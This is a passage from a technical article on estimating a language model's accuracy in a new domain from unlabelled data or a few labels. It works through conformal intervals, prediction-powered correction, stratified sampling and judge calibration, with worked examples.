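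The bounds also have no stated coverage level, such as 95%. Their width depends partly on the size of the ensemble, since adding a sixth discriminator can widen them but never narrow them. The success rate can't replace a stated level, because nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. That range is for independent test sets, and several of these share sentences. Three of the ten also contain the same kind of data as the training set. The other seven have new sentence structures, topics or sources of text, but Yao and Koller had trained the discriminators for the task in every case, so the results don't show how the bounds would do on a new task.

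The midpoints of the bounds were more accurate than the widths suggest. For the T5 discriminators, the midpoints were off by 3.2 points on average, compared with 9.5 for average thresholded confidence. On POS-Brown, the midpoint was off by 1 point despite the 48-point gap between the bounds. On POS-COGS, the bounds were less than 2 points apart but did not contain the true accuracy. Disagreement among the discriminators was therefore a poor predictor of the size of the error.

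### An interval from leave-one-task-out errors

The bias in a new domain is unknown, but the team can measure how large such biases have been on its source tasks. It runs a leave-one-task-out test and records the estimate minus the true accuracy for each task. If K tasks give errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for a new task is

estimate ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

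With 20 tasks, t is 2.09, slightly more than the usual 1.96 because 20 errors give only a rough idea of the spread. The square root, here 1.02, allows for uncertainty in the mean error. If s is 7 points, the interval extends about 15 points on either side (2.09 × 7 × 1.02). For the law questions, it runs from 55% to 85%, which contains the true accuracy of 62%.

Marking about 36 randomly chosen answers would also give an interval of ±15 points when accuracy is 70%. The averaged estimate therefore saved the team from marking only about 36 answers, even though it used 1,000 questions and the interval based on chance alone was one-sixth as wide.

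A standard deviation of 7 points is realistic, and may be optimistic. If the errors follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a mean absolute error of 5.6 points, close to the 6 points that Fu and colleagues reported for their regression in 2023. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's random forests were off by about 9 points on eight benchmarks, even with the better pair of sources. If those errors were centred on zero, the formula would give an interval of about ±28 points, which is roughly as precise as estimating accuracy from a dozen labels.

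The mean error may not be zero. If the estimates for the source tasks were 4 points too high on average, the team should subtract 4 points from the new estimate before adding the interval.

The held-out errors already include luck and training noise, so the team should not add these again. It may need to remove some of the luck if the source tasks are smaller than the target domain. If each source task has 100 questions and the average of g(1 − g) is 0.15, luck has a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Removing this from the 7 points leaves √(7² − 3.9²) = 5.8 points. Adding back the 1.2 points of luck for 1,000 law questions gives √(5.8² + 1.2²), or about 6 points, and an interval of ±13 points instead of ±15.

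### The conformal version

The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with 20 tasks. *Conformal prediction* does not need this assumption. The team sorts the absolute errors on K calibration tasks from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈0.95 × (K + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That error is the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval.

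With 19 calibration tasks, this is the 19th error, the largest. Suppose the new task is *exchangeable* with the calibration tasks, meaning that every ordering of the 20 tasks is equally likely. The new task's error then has a 1/20 chance of being the largest, so the interval misses at most 5% of the time. With 18 tasks, even the largest error guarantees only 18/19 coverage, or 94.7%. A 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration tasks, and a 90% interval needs at least 9.

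If the predictor tends to err in one direction, the team can set the two ends of the interval separately, as *Practical Scaling Laws* does for predictions of loss. For a 95% interval, the true accuracy may then fall beyond each end only 2.5% of the time, which requires at least 39 tasks.

The guarantee requires calibration tasks that played no part in training the predictor. A team with 25 source tasks would have only 6 left for training after setting aside 19 for calibration. Leave-one-task-out errors use the data better, but each comes from a slightly different predictor from the team's final one, so the argument about ranks no longer applies exactly. *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (2026) disclaims a coverage guarantee for its own intervals partly for this reason.

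### What counts as a draw from the same pool

Both kinds of interval treat the target domain as a random draw from the pool that supplied the source tasks. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) describes the idea as drawing a group at random and then drawing observations within it. That paper and *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) prove coverage for new groups under this kind of sampling model, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to groups with a few observations. But these methods predict single observations, which here would mean predicting whether one answer is right. The team wants the average over the group, so it has to treat each task as a single observation.

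Twenty tasks from four benchmarks may be closer to four independent observations than to twenty, since tasks in the same benchmark often share a format and a style of question. Holding out whole benchmarks gives a more realistic spread of errors, but it leaves the team with far fewer than the 19 it needs.

The 95% is also an average over the pool. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) distinguishes it from coverage for a single group. Suppose a pool contains 100 domains, and the predictor is accurate on 95 of them but 30 points too optimistic on the other five. An interval of ±10 points would have 95% coverage over the pool but would miss every time on those five, so the stated coverage would offer no protection for law if law were one of them.

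The team often has reason to think the new domain is unlike the old ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* advises choosing calibration cases that lie in the direction of the extrapolation. If the law questions look harder than any source task, the team could hold out its hardest tasks, train on the easier ones, and set the interval from the errors on the held-out tasks. With so few errors, the interval will have no 95% guarantee, but it will reflect a shift from easier to harder tasks.

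Calibrating on one domain doesn't guarantee the intended coverage on another. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tested conformal sets of answers to multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. When the calibration and test questions came from different subjects, every model had coverage well below 90% on some of the 272 subject pairs, and several models had coverage below 90% on more than half of them. Reweighting the calibration questions to resemble the test subject made coverage more reliable.

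The failure can be far worse. The food study estimated the weight of a meal from a photograph and built 90% intervals from errors on one dataset. In one version, the intervals contained the true weight for 91.6% of new photographs from that dataset, but for only 50.7%, 33.1% and 0.9% of photographs from three other datasets. The calibration set had many photographs, but they all came from one dataset, so it held no information about how errors change between datasets.

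### Measured coverage on new tasks

Very little published work from 2025 or 2026 measures how often a label-free accuracy interval contains the true accuracy on a new task. The closest studies either address a different question or use information that the team with the law questions doesn't have.

Pouget and colleagues ran their filter, which tests for a fall in accuracy, at a significance level of 5%. Among classifiers whose accuracy had fallen on shifted data, it wrongly approved 1.8% in the satellite-image experiments and 3.1% in the genetic-perturbation experiments. These rates are encouraging, but the 5% limit also has to hold in the hardest case, when accuracy has barely fallen. Many of the tests involved larger drops, which are easier to detect, so the overall rate could be below 5% even if the filter approved too many of the close cases. The test accounts only for random error from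 the finite number of images, not for bias.

Other studies predict how a new model will score on a known benchmark. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) builds 95% intervals for these scores, and nearly all of them contained the observed score. Their width came mainly from real variation between models, and much less from uncertainty in the fit. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) fill in missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with a median error of 4.6 points, and add conformal 90% intervals. Both methods learn from other models' scores on the same benchmark, which nobody can calculate for the law questions without an answer key.

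Asking language models for a range does not produce reliable error bars. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, using other results from the same benchmark. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The paper warns against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

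A direct test would need tasks that were not used to set the width of the interval. If a team uses the largest of 20 errors as the width, all 20 intervals contain the truth by construction. The team can instead hold out one task, build that task's interval only from the errors on the others, and repeat this for each task. *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction* (2021) ran a related check on bootstrap intervals for the scores of language-processing systems, comparing each confidence level with the share of true scores inside the interval.

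Such a test also needs many tasks. If the true coverage is 85%, there is still an 18% chance of at most one miss in 20 independent tasks, which is an observed coverage of at least 95%. A collection as large as the 91 datasets of Fu and colleagues would distinguish the two coverage levels much better, because we would expect about 5 misses at 95% coverage and 14 at 85%.

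## Studies that check or correct the estimate with a few labels

The team can measure the bias directly by marking some of the law answers, which it cannot do with unlabelled data alone. In the example of the amended statute, the team's files are identical whether the model's accuracy is 70% or 62%. But if the accuracy is 62% and a lawyer marks 100 randomly chosen answers, about eight of them will be answers that the amendment made wrong.

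The answers the lawyer marks have to be chosen at random. If the lawyer marked only the answers that g scores at 0.4, the team would find a 5-point shortfall there and miss the 10-point shortfall in the larger group scored at 0.9.

Shnitzer and colleagues used their labels, up to 50 per task, as extra training data for the predictor. One can also leave the predictor as it is and use the labels to correct its average.

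### The prediction-powered correction

*Prediction-powered inference* takes the averaged estimate over N unlabelled items and adds the predictor's average error on n labelled ones:

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ g(x_i) + (1/n) Σ (y_j − g(x_j))

If the labelled items are a random sample of the target domain, the second term cancels the bias on average. The sum is therefore correct on average, however bad the predictor is.

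Suppose the team has 100 marked law questions besides the 1,000 unmarked ones. The model is right on 80% of the questions with a predicted correctness of 0.9 and 35% of those with 0.4, so y − g averages −0.10 in the first group and −0.05 in the second. The first group makes up 60% of the questions, so the overall average is 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × (−0.05) = −0.08, and the corrected estimate centres on 70% − 8% = 62%.

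If the labelled and unlabelled items are separate, their variances add up:

Var = Var(g)/N + Var(y − g)/n

In the example, Var(g) is 0.06 and Var(y − g) is 0.188. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.06/1,000 + 0.188/100 = 0.00194, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points. The share of right answers in the 100 labels has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 points. Reaching 4.4 points with labels alone would take 122 labels, so adding the predictor reduces the error as much as about 22 extra labels would.

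If all of g's outputs were 20 points lower, the corrected estimate and its standard error would be exactly the same, because the shift cancels between the two terms. The saving in labels depends on how closely g follows y from item to item. Good ranking is therefore valuable once there are labels to correct the average, even though it is almost no guide to the error of the plain average.

With very few labels, the correction can make the estimate worse. With ten labels, the correction has a standard error of 14 points, much larger than the 8-point bias it removes. In this example, the corrected estimate typically becomes closer to the truth than the uncorrected 70% at about 30 labels.

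### Weighting a poor predictor

If g's outputs are unrelated to correctness, the model is right on 62% of the questions in both groups. The variance of y − g is then 0.236 + 0.06 = 0.296, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, so the team would get a more precise estimate by using the labels alone.

The remedy in *PPI++* (2023) is to multiply g by a weight λ wherever it appears in the formula. As *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains, a weight of 1 gives the full correction and a weight of 0 gives the labels alone. The estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, so one can choose the weight that minimises the variance:

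λ* = Cov(y, g) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(g))

The table gives the standard errors with 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled questions, in percentage points.

| Estimate | g from the law example | g unrelated to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Full correction | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Best weight | 4.4 (λ = 0.82) | 4.9 (λ = 0) |

With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone. But the team has to estimate the weight from its labels, so *PPI++* proves this guarantee only for large samples. A weight based on 20 labels may be far from the best one.

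In *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) adjust the weight as labels come in. They test whether a model's error rate is below a chosen limit, and their test caps the chance of wrongly approving the model, whatever the sample size. Their method tracks several weights between 0 and 1, and after each label it relies more on those that have produced the strongest evidence so far.

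In a simulation with an error rate of 10% and ten judge-scored items per label, the weight settled near 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, near 0.5 for one that was right 90% of the time, and near 0 for one that was right 70% of the time. By the variance formula above, the full correction with the 90% judge would need about 20% more labels than using no judge. Few models have error rates as low as 10% on hard questions, but when one does, even a judge that is right 90% of the time makes mistakes as often as the model.

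Park and colleagues also used the method to find the smallest compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that loses at most 10% of its performance on TriviaQA. With 100 to 300 labels, the method found smaller versions when the judge was accurate than the full correction or labels alone did, and it matched labels alone when the judge was poor. Their proof that the method needs no more labels than the alternatives applies only when the permitted chance of a wrong approval is small enough.

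### The limit on label savings

More unlabelled questions cannot make up for a weak predictor. As their number, N, grows, the best-weighted correction approaches the effect of having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels, where ρ is the correlation between g and y. In the law example ρ² is 0.21, so even with a million unlabelled questions, 100 labels with the correction are at most as informative as 126 without it.

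Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the factor cannot exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. For a judge that gives verdicts of "right" or "wrong", the condition is

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ accuracy of the model under test

where agreement is the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. The labelled items must be a simple random sample. The limit covers every unbiased estimator that uses only the verdicts and labels and does not model how they depend on the question.

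Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that output probabilities, which is the case for a correctness predictor, although here the proof covers only the weighted correction. The argument is short. Let R be g after perfect recalibration on the target, so that R is the true share of right answers among items with the same output. Let b be the model's accuracy. The counterpart of agreement is *soft agreement*, the average probability that R assigns to the actual outcome:

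soft agreement = E[R² + (1 − R)²] = 1 − 2E[R(1 − R)]

With unlimited unlabelled data, the labels give the same precision as b(1 − b)/E[R(1 − R)] times as many labels used alone. If soft agreement is at most b, then E[R(1 − R)] is at least (1 − b)/2, so the factor is at most 2b, and therefore never more than 2. Without the recalibration, g cannot do better.

The limit is 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, so a judge that makes half as many could at best quadruple the value of the labels. On the tweets Rammouz and colleagues used, the linear predictor's verdicts were right 82.5% of the time and the models were right about 81% of the time, which puts the limit at about 2.2.

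High agreement between the judge and the true labels doesn't guarantee that the correction will reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and its approval rate equals the model's accuracy. But its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right, so the correction needs just as many labels as before.

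In experiments with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found savings factors below two on MMLU, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of verdicts, the savings rose for every model. The factor was still below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. The limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test, so better judges don't remove it if the models they judge improve as fast.

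Dorner and colleagues say larger savings are possible on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and on tasks with abundant data for training a specialised evaluator. A correctness predictor trained on many source tasks is an attempt at such an evaluator, but its training data come from other domains.

### Dividing the items into strata

The team can also use the predictor's outputs to help choose which answers to mark. It could treat the 600 questions at 0.9 and the 400 at 0.4 as separate *strata*, mark a random sample from each, and weight each result by the size of its stratum. If it marks 60 answers from the first stratum and 40 from the second, and finds the model right on 80% and 35% of them, the estimate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 35% = 62%. The values 0.9 and 0.4 don't enter the calculation. The standard error is about 4.3 points, the same as the weighted correction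 would give with unlimited unlabelled questions.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this approach with the confidence that models state in their own answers. They sorted the answers into bands of stated confidence and merged the smallest bands. The main test used 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, of which GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% correctly. They simulated 5,000 audits for each combination of label budget and rule for distributing the labels. With 200 labels, the root-mean-square errors were as follows:

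| How the audit distributes 200 labels | Error |
|---|---|
| Equally among the bands | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to the size of each band | 2.46 points |
| Optimally, using the true accuracy of each band | 2.41 points |

Marking 200 answers chosen at random from all 8,000 would give an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional sampling is therefore as accurate as marking about 250 random answers, while the equal split is only as accurate as marking about 75. The equal split does worse because most of GPT-5.5's answers fall in a few confidence bands, so most of the labels go to bands that contain few answers.

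Under the optimal rule, an auditor marks more answers in bands where accuracy is close to 50%, because outcomes vary most there. The auditor doesn't know those accuracies in advance but can estimate them by marking about ten answers in each band first. The auditor must count these pilot answers separately from the later ones in the final estimate. Pooling them can bias the result, because the pilot outcomes determine how many answers the auditor marks next. The table suggests that this extra work would help very little here.

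Stratifying by confidence works even if it is badly calibrated. On 1,000 image questions from MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident, by between 10 and nearly 60 points. Averaging their confidences would not give a useful estimate of accuracy, but the confidences can still separate answers that are more likely to be right from less likely ones. The questions were all multiple choice, and open-ended questions would add disagreement among the people marking the answers.

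Choi and colleagues also tested judge models, using human labels to measure each judge's errors. If a judge approves a share s of right answers, a share α of wrong ones and a share q overall, accuracy is

(q − α) / (s − α)

The judge in the first section approves 95% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones, and 75.5% overall, so the formula estimates accuracy as (75.5 − 30)/(95 − 30) = 70%. This method needed fewer human labels than marking random answers in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with another model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro. In the best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, each human label was worth 1.45 labels on random answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but each label in that pairing was worth only 0.25.

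These results are partly due to the formula, which uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though the same labels also give a direct estimate of the model's accuracy. For the judge that approves 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the formula makes each label worth about 1.05 labels used without a judge, while the best-weighted correction would make it worth up to 1.9. The 50 unfavourable pairings are therefore good evidence against correcting a judge with this formula, but much weaker evidence against using a judge at all.

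### Calibrating a panel of judges

Labels can also correct the individual probabilities. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, asks whether to keep only the most accurate judges or to combine all of them and calibrate the result. The judges choose the better of two responses, and each of the four benchmarks has 38 to 174 judges. Li split each benchmark in half at random 100 times, learned the judges' weights and a three-parameter calibration curve from one half, and tested on the other.

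Weak judges can help because their errors may be predictable. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, since reversing its verdicts gives the same accuracy. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the full panel had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. On the original RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach a loss of 0.01 and the top five needed more than 300. The one exception was LLMBar, where the top ten judges did about as well as the full panel.

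The losses are low enough to need an explanation. On JudgeBench, the panel's combined vote picked the better response 74% of the time before calibration, but its log loss after calibration was 0.016, equivalent to giving the correct response a probability of about 98%. A calibration curve assigns the same probability to all pairs with the same combined score, so it could improve the results this much only if nearly all the mistakes were in one direction, for instance because the better response was usually recorded in the same position. The full panel's advantage may not carry over to data without such a pattern.

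The calibration labels also came from the same benchmark as the test items, so the figure of 75 labels applies to a team that grades answers from its own target domain, not to one that calibrates on contracts and then estimates accuracy on law.

### Recalibrating across domains

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examines whether the gap in accuracy between two domains shows when a recalibration curve fitted in one will fail in the other. Thirteen judges stated the probability that a small model's answer was right in eight domains, including school mathematics, code and summaries. The study tested 1,176 transfers of a curve from one domain to another.

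Each domain had 40 items. When a domain was the target, 16 of its items were a labelled probe for measuring the gap and the other 24 were the test set. In the main set of 448 transfers, the correlation between the gap and the change in Brier score from recalibration was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When a second model wrote the answers, the correlation was 0.09. The first correlation would have been 0.44 if the labels used to measure the gap had included the test items.

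These samples are too small to show that the true gap is uninformative. The standard error can be 12.5 points for an accuracy measured on 16 items, and nearly 18 points for the difference between two such accuracies. That much noise would hide a moderate relationship. The 24 test items are also too few to judge any single transfer, and Afrin and Shihab draw conclusions only from averages over many transfers.

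The study is more informative about how to use the 16 labels. Temperature scaling adjusts one number, while *Platt scaling* also fits a shift up or down. The table gives the average change in Brier score on the 448 transfers and the share of transfers in which it got worse.

| Method | Labels used for fitting | Change in Brier score | Share made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one source domain | −0.147 | 13% |
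| Temperature scaling | all domains except the target | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from one source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 12% |

The choice of method accounts for most of the contrast Afrin and Shihab emphasise, between 9% for temperature scaling with target labels and 34% for Platt scaling with source labels. For temperature scaling, switching from source to target labels lowers the share only from 13% to 9%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Target labels matter much more for Platt scaling, whose shift depends on how accurate the answers are in each domain.

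The best Brier score is also only slightly better than the 0.25 from always outputting 0.5. Temperature scaling on the target lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, but much of that improvement may come from pulling overconfident probabilities towards 0.5. That would do little for an averaged estimate, which would move towards 50% whatever the true accuracy.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a test that rejects a recalibration curve when the accuracy gap proves that its calibration error is too large. The test makes six allowances for sampling error. With 16 labels per domain, they total about 2.7, but the gap can't exceed 1, so the test could never reject a curve. With 1,024 labels per domain, it detected only 13% of the harmful transfers. Comparing the curve's average output with the labels in the target domain is a simpler test and needs far fewer labels.

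### Using several classifiers at once

When several models do the same task, their scores together give more information about the right answer than one model's score. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses this information in a method called SSME. SSME treats the items as a mixture of groups, one for each possible label, and learns which combinations of scores are typical of each group. The labelled items show which label each group corresponds to, and the unlabelled items refine the estimates of each group's typical scores. SSME then gives each unlabelled item a probability for each label and evaluates every classifier against those probabilities.

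With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, SSME estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.5 points over five yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting hospital admission. The next-best method had an average error of 3.4 points. Compared with using the labels alone, SSME reduced the error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100. For classifiers built from language models, it reduced the error by a factor of 2.3 over all the measures tested.

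The factor-of-two limit doesn't rule out such gains, because SSME combines several classifiers and its estimate doesn't have to be unbiased. SSME relies on the scores forming groups that match the true labels. Like the self-training ensembles, it could therefore miss the 80 outdated answers if all the classifiers made the same mistake. A sample of 20 labels would probably include only one or two of the outdated answers, with a 19% chance of including none.

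### Labels needed to detect a bias of 8 points

To test for bias, the team can average y − g over its labelled questions and divide by the standard error. If the result is more than 1.96 away from zero, the bias is significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true bias must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. In the law example y − g has a standard deviation of 0.433, so the number of labels needed is

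n = (2.80 × 0.433 / 0.08)² ≈ 230

| Random labels | Standard error of the measured bias | Chance of detecting 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.8 points | 11% |
| 50 | 6.1 points | 26% |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 46% |
| 230 | 2.9 points | 80% |
| 310 | 2.5 points | 90% |

The team would need about 60 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point bias, and over 900 for a 4-point bias. If it cares only about these 1,000 questions and draws its sample from them, 187 labels give an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point bias, because the labeled answers are then a sizeable share of the total. With 50 labels, the test would miss an 8-point bias about three times out of four, so a result that isn't significant is weak evidence against a bias of that size.

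Once the team has 230 labels, the predictor adds little. The share of correct answers among the labeled questions gives the model's accuracy to within 6.3 points at 95% confidence, and adding the predictor's outputs for the 1,000 unlabeled questions narrows that margin to 5.8 points.
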